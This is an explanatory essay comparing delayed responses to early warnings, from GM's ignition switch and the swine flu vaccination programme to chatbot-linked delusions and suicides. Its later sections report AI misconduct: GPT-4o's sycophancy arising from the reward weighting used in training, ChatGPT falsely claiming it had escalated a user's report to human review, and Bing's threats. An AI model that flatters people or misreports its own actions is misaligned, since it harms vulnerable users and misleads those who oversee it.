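In the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other small General Motors (GM) cars, the ignition key turned too easily. A knock from the driver's knee or the weight of a heavy key ring could move it from "run" to "accessory" while the car was moving. The engine then stalled, the driver lost power steering and power brakes, and the front airbags might not inflate in a crash.

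GM had evidence that its ignition switch was faulty before production began in 2002. Prototype tests showed that the switch fell below the company's own specification, but the engineer in charge approved it (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against General Motors*). In 2004, a Cobalt stalled on GM's test track when the driver's knee grazed the key fob (MPR News, *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes*, 2014). The same thing happened to an engineer in 2005, and GM categorised his report as an annoyance, as its chief executive, Mary Barra, confirmed at a hearing (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *The GM Ignition Switch Recall*, 2016).

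GM later hired a lawyer, Anton Valukas, to find out why the recall had taken so long. Valukas (2014) told the Senate in *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls* that the engineers knew about the stalls but didn't consider them a safety issue. They reasoned that a driver could still steer a stalled car to the side of the road, according to a passage from his full report quoted by the consumer group Center for Auto Safety (2014). The engineers investigating the Cobalt in 2004 and 2005 didn't understand that turning the key to "accessory" also disabled the airbags.

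GM treated stalling as a matter of "customer convenience", meaning "something annoying but not particularly problematic", according to Valukas's report, quoted in Jalopnik's *GM's Scathing Internal Inquiry Is A Tale Of Bureaucratic Incompetence*.

The convenience label changed how GM handled the defect. Once a carmaker decides that a defect affects safety, it has five working days to tell the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and must also notify owners. A convenience problem has no such deadline, so GM's committees debated whether each possible repair was worth the money. They rejected a change to the key that would have cost less than a dollar per car. GM sent dealers tips on avoiding stalls and in June 2005 assured the public that the switch was not a safety concern. Because engineers had no reason to look for deaths behind a convenience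 complaint, they were unlikely to find the evidence that would have led GM to change the label.

Some GM employees saw the danger. In October 2005 one was driving home in a 2006 Chevrolet Impala when she hit a pothole at 45 miles an hour and the engine cut out, forcing the car behind to swerve around her. She wrote to colleagues, "I think this is a serious safety problem", and predicted a big recall. GM recalled the Impala in June 2014, though Barra said the company knew of no deaths connected with that recall.

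In 2006 the engineer who had approved the Cobalt's switch authorised a stronger version but kept the same part number. Investigators later couldn't understand why cars from 2008 onwards had such a different accident record when the switch was supposedly the same. An unrecorded change to a chatbot could mislead investigators in the same way.

GM also taught its staff to avoid alarming language. NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2014), the settlement over the late recall, includes slides from a 2008 training session that list words to avoid, including "serious", "safety" and "problem", all of which the Impala driver used. Some of the advice was sensible. A note that the wipers ran for a few seconds and then stopped for several minutes is more useful to an engineer than "unbelievable engineering screw up". But the slides also gave "Dangerous ... almost caused accident" as an example of an unhelpful comment,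 although someone judging severity needs to know about a near-accident. One of the slides listed "not recognizing buds of problems" as a recurring reason for recalls.

GM staff knew from 2007 that airbags were failing to inflate in Cobalt crashes. Outsiders connected these failures to the switch that year, but GM did not, even though its own databases held relevant information. By 2011 GM's outside lawyers were warning that it might face punitive damages for failing to deal with the airbag problem. The engineer then told investigators that he had never changed the switch. In 2013 an expert working for a dead driver's family took two switches apart and compared them, which GM hadn't done in more than seven years of investigation. GM didn't recall the Cobalt until ten months later, in February 2014.

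Nobody at GM seemed responsible for completing the work. Barra described the "GM nod", in which everyone in a meeting agreed to a plan and then left with no intention of carrying it out. One employee was reluctant to push hard on safety because he believed his predecessor had lost his job for doing so.

The regulator, NHTSA, also missed its chance to act. *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts*, a report by the DOT Office of Inspector General, says the agency identified the airbag failures as a potential safety issue but decided not to investigate. The report links the defective switches to more than 110 deaths. GM had acknowledged 15 deaths by September 2015.

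Accounts differ on how much of this was an honest mistake. Valukas told Congress that he had found nobody who recognised the information as a safety matter and deliberately withheld it. The Center for Auto Safety's *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* calls his report damage control. Stalling had already led to more than 300 safety recalls across the industry, and GM had lost a court case over whether loss of power on the road was a safety defect. The wrong label can explain much of the early delay. But by spring 2012 some GM staff, including supervisors and lawyers, knew that the switch could disable the airbags, so the label can't explain why GM then took about 20 months to tell the regulator. In 2015 GM admitted that it had failed to disclose the defect.

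The action lag was about 12 years, measured from the prototype tests to the recall. It would be about four years if the stronger switch of 2006 counted as the first effective action, but that change protected only people who bought later cars, and owners of earlier cars were not told about it.

### The European Environment Agency's lessons

The European Environment Agency drew twelve lessons from its first set of cases. The table lists the eight most relevant to monitoring. The other four are mainly about how governments should assess a technology and its alternatives.

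| Lesson, with its original number | Where it could have helped |
|---|---|
| 2. Provide long-term monitoring and research into early warnings | The Public Health Service never continued the 1925 study of leaded petrol |
| 3. Look for blind spots and gaps in knowledge | Nobody tested thalidomide on pregnant animals before people took it |
| 4. Reduce obstacles to learning between disciplines | A geochemist, not a toxicologist, showed that "normal" lead levels weren't natural |
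| 5. Account for real-world conditions | Drivers hang heavy key rings from the ignition |
| 8. Use lay and local knowledge alongside expertise | Nobody checked the deaths in the asbestos carding room |
| 10. Keep regulation independent of interested parties | The lead industry paid for the research that officials relied on |
| 11. Reduce institutional obstacles to learning and action | GM's engineers knew about the stalls but not their effect on the airbags |
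| 12. Avoid "paralysis by analysis" when there are reasonable grounds for concern | GM staff delayed the recall until they could fully explain the problem |

The settlement with GM turned the last lesson into a rule. The company may no longer postpone a meeting to decide on a safety recall on the basis that it hasn't found the exact cause of a defect or a way to repair it. The lessons are less specific than this rule, and none of them defines how much evidence amounts to reasonable grounds.

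### When a warning deserves little weight

Most weak signals lead nowhere, and an official who fully investigated every one would have no time for the serious cases. Barra pointed out, for example, that cars also stall when they run out of petrol. Studies can exaggerate a hazard as well as miss it. Grandjean lists three common reasons for exaggeration: researchers do not fully account for other causes, they form a hypothesis after seeing the data, and journals prefer to publish positive findings.

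A few cases deserve more weight when the illness is rare, as with McBride's three babies. The European Environment Agency describes three chemicals, including the hormone drug diethylstilboestrol, for which regulators acted promptly after four to seven cases of a very rare cancer or reduced sperm counts. Someone who acted on the rare cancers but not on seven heart attacks among people taking rofecoxib would have been weighing the evidence properly rather than discounting it.

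But, as with the smoke alarm, a warning that is probably wrong can still deserve a simple check. Without anyone taking a product off sale, an official in 1906 could have asked the asbestos factory who had worked in its carding room, and GM could have compared two switches on a bench years before the family's expert did.

The DOT Office of Inspector General criticised NHTSA for emphasising the problems most likely to end in a recall. This is an understandable way to use a small staff, but it disadvantages unfamiliar faults, which start with the least evidence. A regulator could reserve some investigations for poorly understood faults that might kill people. It would then have fewer staff for the cases it already knows how to solve, and some of the reserved investigations would find nothing.

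## How often are early alarms wrong, and what do they cost?

Investigating a false alarm takes some staff time, but acting on one can do much more harm. In 1976 the United States vaccinated about 45 million people against an epidemic that never came, and the vaccine seems to have made several hundred of them seriously ill. Anyone who wants regulators to act sooner needs to know how often early warnings are wrong, but nobody has a reliable figure. The best-known study found only four false alarms among 88 alleged ones, but that count depends heavily on which side bears the burden of proof.

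### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, collected 88 cases that somebody had called an overreaction. They searched the literature and interviewed experts, but a few books supplied most of the cases. Hansen and Tickner later presented the results in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the European Environment Agency's second volume.

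A case counted as a false alarm only if a government had acted against a suspected risk, for example with a ban or a warning label, and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the activity did not pose that risk. Deciding to do more research did not count as action.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain, which damaged mountain forests in the eastern United States |
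| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Alarm, but no regulation | 11 | The measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism |
| Critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power, where critics ignored radioactive waste |
| Trade-off between two risks | 6 | Nitrites in bacon, which can form carcinogens but prevent botulism |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu, saccharin, food irradiation, southern corn leaf blight |

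All four false alarms were American. The United States required a warning label on the sweetener saccharin in 1977 because it caused bladder cancer in rats, but most scientists now think it does not cause it in humans. The FDA withdrew permission to irradiate canned bacon in 1968, after animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving young. In 1981, a World Health Organization review found irradiated food safe to eat. In 1971, the Department of Agriculture arranged for extra planting because it expected a corn disease to ruin much of the harvest. The disease returned but did far less damage than the year before, probably because of the weather.

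Some of these mistakes did little harm because people had alternatives. Food producers could still reduce contamination through better hygiene, and Hansen and Tickner think the saccharin warning encouraged companies to develop other sweeteners. The swine flu programme did more damage.

### The swine flu programme

In January 1976 soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with flu, and one died after a forced march. The virus resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918–19. Sencer and Millar (2006) write in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* that the Fort Dix virus had spread from person to person, infecting more than 200 recruits, and that nobody under 50 had antibodies to it. In 1976 Sencer was director of the Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal agency that led the response.

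The government had to decide quickly. Manufacturers grew flu vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs and had just finished that year's batch. If they slaughtered the roosters as usual, they could not restart production for several months. According to the memo proposing the programme, the government could tolerate "unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness". The planned cost of about $135 million was less than 4% of what the 1968 flu pandemic had cost the country.

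One member of the CDC's advisory committee suggested making the vaccine but storing it until the danger was clearer. The objection, a serious one, was that distribution took too long. In 1957 doctors had given only about a quarter of the doses before the main outbreaks began. But according to Hansen and Tickner, the minutes show no real discussion of the idea. British researchers then infected six volunteers with the virus. Four developed minor symptoms, and the researchers concluded that a pandemic was very unlikely, but the programme went ahead.

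Within ten weeks of the first vaccinations, doctors were reporting cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease that can cause paralysis. Some people develop it every year without any vaccine. According to Sencer and Millar, investigators therefore had to ask whether there were more cases than expected and, if so, whether more people were falling ill or doctors were just looking harder. Most experts decided that the excess was real, and the government stopped the programme on 16 December. *Risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome after 2010–2011 influenza vaccination* cites a later estimate of about ten extra cases per million vaccinations, or about 450 among the 45 million people vaccinated.

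Swine flu did not reappear anywhere that winter. Federal and state agencies had spent more than $120 million, and over 4,100 lawsuits probably cost the government about $100 million more. Sencer, who lost his job, and Millar still say it is better to overreact than underreact when lives are at stake, though they are defending their own programme.

The forecast may have been reasonable even though no epidemic came. A correct forecast of a 10% chance is followed by no epidemic nine times out of ten. Hansen and Tickner count the case as a false alarm but doubt that the decision was a mistake, given what people knew then. Starting to vaccinate people while the virus had appeared nowhere else was harder to defend. A vaccine stockpile would have been slower to use, but it would have spared people the side effects while the government waited.

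### Who has to prove what

In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) welcomed the idea of counting false alarms but objected to how Hansen and colleagues had done it. He argued that they had labelled many uncertain risks as real, for example by treating regulators' deliberately cautious upper limits as true values and statistical associations as known causes. Such criteria could classify even a non-existent risk as real, which would explain why their study found so few false alarms.

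The later chapter doesn't fully answer this. It says a real risk requires a hazard and exposure to it. Its list of real risks includes benzene in Perrier mineral water, which would meet those criteria whether or not the amount could make anyone ill. Hansen and colleagues replied to Cox in the same journal issue, and the chapter keeps the same four false alarms. It concedes that the sorting is partly subjective and that other researchers might reach a different number.

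The definition also puts the burden of proof on whoever calls an alarm false. If the evidence gave each of the 32 unresolved risks a 60% chance of being harmless, about 19 would probably be harmless, but none would count as a false alarm because none would reach the 67% threshold. Someone who thinks regulators should have to prove harm might count all 32, which would raise the total from four to 36, or 41% of the list. If we consider only the 28 real risks and the four false alarms, one in eight was false.

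Hansen and Tickner count a warning as a false alarm only if it led to government action, which also excludes some harmful mistakes. In 1998 a study of 12 children suggested a link between the MMR vaccine and autism. Large studies found no link, and ten of the study's authors withdrew their support for its interpretation in 2004. Hansen and Tickner do not count this as a false alarm because health agencies recommended the vaccine throughout, even though vaccination rates in Britain fell.

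None of these percentages is the share of all warnings that are false. People looking for overreactions supplied most of the list, so it should contain more false alarms than a random sample of warnings would. But it also misses pointless restrictions that were too minor for anyone to write about. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed hazards. To show that, they would have to count both kinds of error in a full list of warnings.

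They also suggest that regulators have focused on avoiding false alarms. If so, a low number of past false alarms is a poor guide to how many there would be if regulators acted on weaker evidence.

Allan Mazur of Syracuse University used a different list, 31 public controversies between 1948 and 1971 that an earlier researcher had identified. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book, reports that 18 of the warnings were valid and 13, or 42%, were not. His list is probably a better guide to well-publicised warnings, but it leaves out warnings that never became controversial.

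### Antidepressants and young people

A warning can be right and still lead to harm. In May 2003 the British medicines regulator told doctors not to give the antidepressant paroxetine to patients under 18, because trial data, much of it unpublished, had raised concern about suicidal thoughts and behaviour. The FDA issued its own advice a few days later.

Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry (2020) report in *Duty to Warn* that the trials had classified suicidal events inconsistently, so the FDA asked experts at Columbia University to reclassify them without knowing who had taken a drug and who a placebo. Across 23 trials, the odds of suicidal thoughts or behaviour were 1.71 times as high on antidepressants as on placebo (95% confidence interval 1.14 to 2.77). *The addition of fluoxetine to cognitive behavioural therapy for youth depression (YoDA-C)* gives the FDA's absolute figures as 4% on the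 drugs and 2% on placebo. None of the young people in the trials died by suicide. In October 2004 the FDA announced a boxed warning, which it later extended to young adults.

The result depended on what researchers measured. When the manufacturer of paroxetine reviewed its own trials, it found suicidal events in 3.4% of young patients on the drug and 0.9% of those on placebo, but the questions about suicide on the depression rating scales showed no difference.

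The apparent risk also depended on how events were counted. In a publicly funded trial of 439 depressed adolescents, ten of the 109 on fluoxetine alone had a suicidal event, compared with three of the 112 on placebo. A later paper on the same trial counted 12 in the placebo group. Nine of those 12 were taking antidepressants by the time of the event, but the paper kept them in their original group. With this count, the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant.

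Critics of the FDA's boxed warning on antidepressants for young people say it frightened doctors and families away from treatment. In *Intended And Unintended Outcomes After FDA Pediatric Antidepressant Warnings*, Soumerai, Koppel and colleagues (2024) found 34 studies of outcomes after the warnings and selected 11 that met their design criteria. According to Howell, in *The potential danger of unintended outcomes after FDA pediatric antidepressant warnings*, the review concluded that the warnings may have reduced mental health care and increased drug poisonings and suicides. Patient Care Online (2024) reported that Soumerai recommended that the FDA downgrade the boxed warning or consider removing it.

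Spielmans and colleagues had already criticised several studies of this kind. One attributed a rise in youth suicides between 2003 and 2004 to the warning, but the warning didn't come until October 2004, and the suicide rate hardly changed the following year. Another linked a fall in prescriptions to suicide attempts. The fall was less than one percentage point, and the study used poisonings with psychiatric drugs as a proxy for attempts.

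The evidence that the drugs raised the risk of suicidal thoughts and behaviour is stronger than the evidence about the warning's effects, because the drug trials randomly assigned patients to a drug or placebo, whereas the warning was not randomly assigned. Goodman and Storch (2020) point out in *Duty to Warn*, a commentary on Spielmans's paper, that most of the data on the warning's consequences are correlational. Goodman had chaired the FDA committee behind the warning. The FDA had wanted doctors to watch young patients more closely, but Soumerai's review found only one study of whether they did, according to HMP Global Learning Network.

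Under Hansen and Tickner's definition, the boxed warning could not be a false alarm even if it led to deaths, because the risk it described was real. Counting false alarms therefore leaves out some of the harm that warnings can do. A warning about chatbots could do similar harm if it led a distressed person to give up a chatbot and find no other help.

### Radio, comics and television

People have worried about almost every new medium, and many of those worries now seem absurd. Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, describes the work of Mary Preston, an American paediatrician who studied hundreds of children and reported in 1941 that more than half were severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas. She compared their habit to a chronic alcoholic's drinking. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comics for contributing to children's maladjustment, and his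 work helped bring in restrictions. Teenage aggression continued, and people then blamed television, video games and song lyrics.

Orben describes a cycle with four stages. It begins when a new technology takes up more of children's time and adults connect it with some existing worry, such as youth violence. Politicians then adopt the cause, which is easier than dealing with inequality, and ask scientists for answers. The scientists have no shared theory of how media affect people, so they start again with the broad question of whether the technology is harmful. They take years to reach more useful questions, such as which content affects which children. By then a newer technology has usually caught the public's attention, and the cycle restarts.

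On this account, panics end because people move on, often before researchers have settled the question. This weakens the argument that people were once afraid of the radio too. Forgetting a worry doesn't show that it was wrong, and even if radio was harmless, that is little evidence about a chatbot that replies to one person for hours. Protzko and Schooler, in *What I Didn't Grow Up With Is Dangerous*, study how personal experience affects which technologies people see as a danger to the young, but make no claim about whether any of those technologies is harmful.

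### Telling a panic about chatbots from a real signal

Mazur found that warnings heavily promoted in the press were neither more nor less likely to be valid than others. Valid warnings came more often from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than from government officials or campaigners, and they tended to appear on their own rather than amid other health scares. By these standards, a bereaved family's warning about a chatbot, arriving after years of alarm about social media, would be less likely to be valid. But Lucy Deane, a government official, was right about asbestos. A pattern in 31 old cases can slightly change the estimated odds that a new warning is valid, but it cannot settle the question.

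Looking at what the warning claims is more useful. Orben asks researchers to specify which use of a technology they mean, whom it affects, over what period and by how much, and to consider whether the technology changes people or people's problems change how they use it. The claim "Chatbots are driving people mad" lacks this detail, and a critic in 1941 could have said the same about radio. A more specific claim, invented here as an example, is that people with a history of mania who talk to a chatbot for four hours a night are twice as likely to enter hospital within a month as similar people who don't, and that the long conversations begin before the first symptoms. Researchers could test whether this is true.

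Anyone counting cases also needs to check whether the total has risen above its usual level, as investigators did with Guillain-Barré syndrome. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten hospitals together admit 400 people with psychosis in a typical month. After a news story, doctors start asking about chatbots, and the number of records that mention one rises from five to 50. If total admissions stay near 400, most of the increase in mentions probably comes from doctors asking. If admissions rise to 470, there is probably another cause, because chance alone typically moves the monthly total by only about 20. That cause could be chatbots or something else, such as a new street drug. If chatbots caused only ten extra admissions a month, normal variation in the total would hide them.

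Like the Columbia experts, researchers could also hide the suspected cause from whoever judges the cases. They could remove every mention of chatbots from patients' notes and ask psychiatrists to date the first symptoms. A separate team could then use the chat logs to check whether heavy use began before or after that date.

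## What happened to the first warnings about chatbots?

In 2020, two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the company's staff were already arguing about people who had become emotionally dependent on a chatbot. Much of what outsiders know about that argument comes from Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Some spoke with the company's approval, while others stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs.

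### The 2020 debate over Replika

Replika, an app on which people create a chatbot friend, used a language model from OpenAI in 2020. It boomed during the pandemic, and many users fell in love with their companions, according to Artem Rodichev, then its head of AI. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote on forums that they needed their companions "for managing depression, anxiety, suicidal tendencies". Steven Adler, who was working on safety and policy research at OpenAI, recalled these posts years later.

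Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at the company, tested the model, which nobody had trained to give therapy. When she asked about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, it sometimes replied with disturbing, detailed guidance. Krueger and some colleagues thought letting Replika use the model was risky. Others argued that adults should be free to do what they wanted.

OpenAI and Replika eventually parted ways, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content. The ban did not address the dependence described in the forum posts, because a person can depend on a companion that never sends an erotic message. Krueger has since said that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". She said this in hindsight, but she had run her tests at the time, and OpenAI could have repeated them on every new model. By 2025, it did check answers about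 suicide before a release.

### Bing, an editorial and the first deaths

In February 2023 Microsoft built OpenAI's technology into its search engine, Bing. In long conversations the chatbot made threats, and it told a New York Times columnist that it loved him. Within two weeks Microsoft limited each conversation to five exchanges, saying that very long ones could confuse the model. The company soon began to relax the limit. The episode also started a discussion at OpenAI about how a model that didn't behave as its developers intended might manipulate people.

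That August the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard published an editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin*, asking whether chatbots would cause delusions in people prone to psychosis. A chatbot's replies are so lifelike that the user easily feels there is a person at the other end, while knowing there isn't. Østergaard thought this contradiction might feed delusions. He made up five examples, including a patient who believes that a foreign intelligence agency is using the chatbot to spy on him.

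Østergaard had no cases to report when he wrote his first editorial. Like Mansfield Clark's 1922 letter about lead dust, it used what was known about the product to predict a harm. The editorial had little visible effect, although a few psychiatric clinics could easily have started asking patients about chatbots. By 2025, users and worried relatives were writing to Østergaard about real cases, and he described his first editorial as guesswork.

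By then, relatives had raised the alarm about several deaths. In March 2023 the newspaper *La Libre* reported that a Belgian man in his thirties had died by suicide after about six weeks of intense conversations with a chatbot on the app Chai. He had been extremely anxious about climate change. His widow believed he would still be alive without the chatbot. The company behind the app added a message offering crisis support.

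Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking to a companion chatbot on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. She alleged that it had designed a product that drew children into dependent relationships, and that it had no adequate response when her son wrote about suicide. Character.AI announced new safety measures on the day the lawsuit became public. In November 2025 it barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its chatbots. The company and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed in January 2026 to settle with her and several other families, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had contributed to Setzer's death.

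### The emails of March 2025

In March 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received many puzzling emails. The senders said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman forwarded the messages to a few senior colleagues and asked them to investigate. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said this drew the company's attention to "new behaviour we hadn't seen before".

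Many of these people were delighted with the product, so a company looking only for complaints might have counted them as satisfied customers. Altman treated the emails as odd, but OpenAI could not tell how many other users were having such conversations. Its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

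That same month, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published research in which the heaviest users of ChatGPT had the worst outcomes on average. OpenAI's safety researchers suggested prompting people to take a break during very long sessions. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and poorly designed, and the researchers weren't sure how hard to press the product team. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the suggestion "fell by the wayside" until months later, after reports of severe effects on some users.

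The colleagues' criticism may have been fair, since unhappiness could have led people to use ChatGPT more. But even if the researchers had been wrong, the only harm from a reminder to take a break would have been that some users had to dismiss it.

### How the April 2025 update was trained

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the default model for most ChatGPT users. A week later, the company admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

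Part of the cause was reinforcement learning, a late stage of training. The model writes responses to a prompt, and several reward signals score each response. One signal might measure whether the answer is correct and another whether it is safe. Training then makes high-scoring responses more likely. The result depends on which signals the developers choose and how much weight they give each one.

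For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user shows the model a weak business plan. An honest answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for user approval. A flattering one scores 0.6 for quality and 0.9 for approval. If approval has weight w and quality has weight 1 − w, the total rewards are:

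Honest answer: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.8 − 0.3w

Flattering answer: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w

Raising approval's weight, w, from a tenth of the total to half lowers the honest answer's score from 0.77 to 0.65 and raises the flattering answer's from 0.63 to 0.75. The flattering answer moves ahead once w passes 1/3. This can happen without anyone deciding to reward flattery, and the quality scores stay the same throughout.

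OpenAI thought that several changes had together weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Each change had looked like an improvement when engineers tested it alone. The company also suspected that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the sycophancy worse.

### Good test scores and a bad feeling

Engineers produced many candidate versions and kept the few that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety. OpenAI then ran A/B tests, which assign different versions to small groups of users. A version known internally as HH did best. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back every day, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

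For the one remaining check, a team called Model Behavior, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, tried each new version in what staff called a "vibe check". A member of the team said that HH had felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

In OpenAI's slightly different account, sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in the hands-on testing, but some testers were more concerned about tone and style, and some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The two accounts may describe the same conversations, since excessive praise is both a matter of tone and a form of sycophancy.

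It mattered that the problem was classed as one of tone, just as it mattered that General Motors classed a stalling car as a customer inconvenience. OpenAI's safety tests, which focused on malicious users seeking help to cause harm, could block a release, but problems of tone could not. The company also had no release test for sycophancy, though a researcher had warned about "sycophant models" in 2021 and its rival Anthropic had developed a test for them in 2022.

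OpenAI had to weigh good scores against a few experts' discomfort, and it released HH. It later wrote, "Unfortunately, this was the wrong call". The decision is easier to understand given what OpenAI knew then, because the testers couldn't say how sycophantic the model was or whom it might hurt. But the A/B test could not have answered their objection, because if users like flattery, a model that flatters them will do well in a test of what they like.

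### Release, rollback and the March version

The release of the ChatGPT update began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Altman said it had improved "both intelligence and personality". Users immediately complained that ChatGPT was praising everything they wrote. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential.

By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the worst of the behaviour. The full rollback started on Monday and took about 24 hours. OpenAI had removed the new version from general use within five days of starting to release it.

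However, OpenAI replaced HH with GG, a version from late March that was also sycophantic. GG was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman had called "too sycophant-y and annoying". OpenAI publicly described the restored version as "more balanced", which may have been true compared with HH. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company didn't want to go back further because it would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding.

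HH was in general use for only a few days, so it can explain few of the cases that people reported that spring and summer. GG cannot explain emails that Altman received earlier in March, before GG was released.

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* compared the episode with OpenAI's public commitments to "rigorous measurement" and "proactive risk mitigation", and concluded that the company had released the update prematurely. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a release, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions. It also promised to announce small updates and describe their known weaknesses. It had hardly publicised this update because it expected the effect to be subtle.

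OpenAI also wrote that it had not seen people using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice" as much even a year earlier. That may be accurate for ChatGPT, but some OpenAI staff had debated this kind of use in 2020, when it involved another company's chatbot.

### Allan Brooks reports his own case

Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto, fell into a delusional spiral in May 2025, after the rollback. ChatGPT assured him that he had invented a mathematical formula that could break the internet, and advised him to warn national security agencies. He had no history of mental illness, according to Fortune (2025). After about three weeks he freed himself from the belief with help from another chatbot, Google's Gemini. The experience left him shaken and worried that he had an undiagnosed mental disorder.

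Brooks gave his transcripts, more than a million words, to Steven Adler, who had left OpenAI by then. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) describes how Brooks tried to report his experience. He first told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know about it, and ChatGPT replied that it was escalating the conversation for internal review. When he asked whether this was true, it said it had manually triggered a flag. A few hours later, it said the conversation was awaiting human review as a "high-severity incident".

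None of this had happened. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT cannot send a conversation to a human reviewer or see whether an automatic system has flagged one. Someone less persistent than Brooks would have left believing that the company had his report. According to Adler, another distressed user, who died that April, had believed that ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives.

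Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team. He described severe psychological effects, offered the full transcripts and warned that others might not be as lucky. According to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals*, he received several automated messages before he reached a person. The support team explained how to change the name that ChatGPT used for him and what it remembered about him. He objected that this was "a serious report of psychological harm" and asked for the safety or legal team. In a second reply, support told him that chatbots make mistakes and suggested pressing the thumbs-down button. He wrote a third time and attached files of excerpts, but saw no sign that anyone had read them.

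Adler sympathises with the support staff, who receive an enormous number of questions and are mostly untrained in dealing with people in crisis. Those conditions excuse their first reply more than their third. Brooks's report contained much of what an investigator would want, including dates, a complete record and a first-hand description of the harm. Drug companies receive few reports this detailed.

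### What OpenAI's own classifiers found

In March 2025 OpenAI and MIT published a set of classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, for studying how people interact emotionally with ChatGPT. Adler ran some of them on a sample of 200 messages from the chatbot to Brooks. More than 85% of the messages showed "unwavering agreement" with him, and more than 90% affirmed that he was unique or special.

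High scores alone are not enough to identify a delusional spiral. A chatbot that keeps agreeing with a student's correct algebra might also score highly for agreement, so the percentages would be more informative if compared with those for ordinary conversations. The classifiers measured the chatbot's replies, not Brooks's state of mind. But the classifiers existed two months before his crisis began. If OpenAI had been running them on live conversations, it could at least have flagged his for review, because few people receive hundreds of pages of continuous praise.

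### What the Raine family alleges

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that the chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family what he intended, and that its last messages included instructions. His parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, the first of five wrongful-death lawsuits the company faced by November.

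The parents' complaint contains figures about OpenAI's monitoring, all of them allegations. OpenAI's moderation software is said to have flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, of which 181 scored above 50% for confidence and 23 above 90%. The family alleges that these flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April, and that OpenAI neither ended the conversations nor alerted anyone. (Hill and Valentino-DeVries date his first conversations about suicide to March, later than the first alleged flags.)

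OpenAI denied in court that it had caused his death. It said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had bypassed its safeguards in breach of its terms, and that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. His earlier suicidal thoughts could weaken the claim that ChatGPT caused his death, but if the family's figures are right, they don't explain why the company did nothing about the flags. If a system detects danger and only sends the user another message, it relies on that user to act.

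The figures also suggest that counting flags per account each week would be a better way to sort them. A reviewer who saw one of Adam's messages on its own might have thought it ambiguous, or no worse than thousands of others that day. A weekly count for his account would have shown the alleged rise from three to 20. Drug regulators can rarely follow one patient like this, but a chatbot company already stores each user's conversations in order.

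In other cases, nobody outside the company could see the most serious warning signs. Before her death, Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American health policy analyst, told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but did not tell her parents, her best friend or her therapist, according to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). Her mother knew that she was anxious and sleeping badly, but put it down to job hunting.

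### Who reads the flagged conversations?

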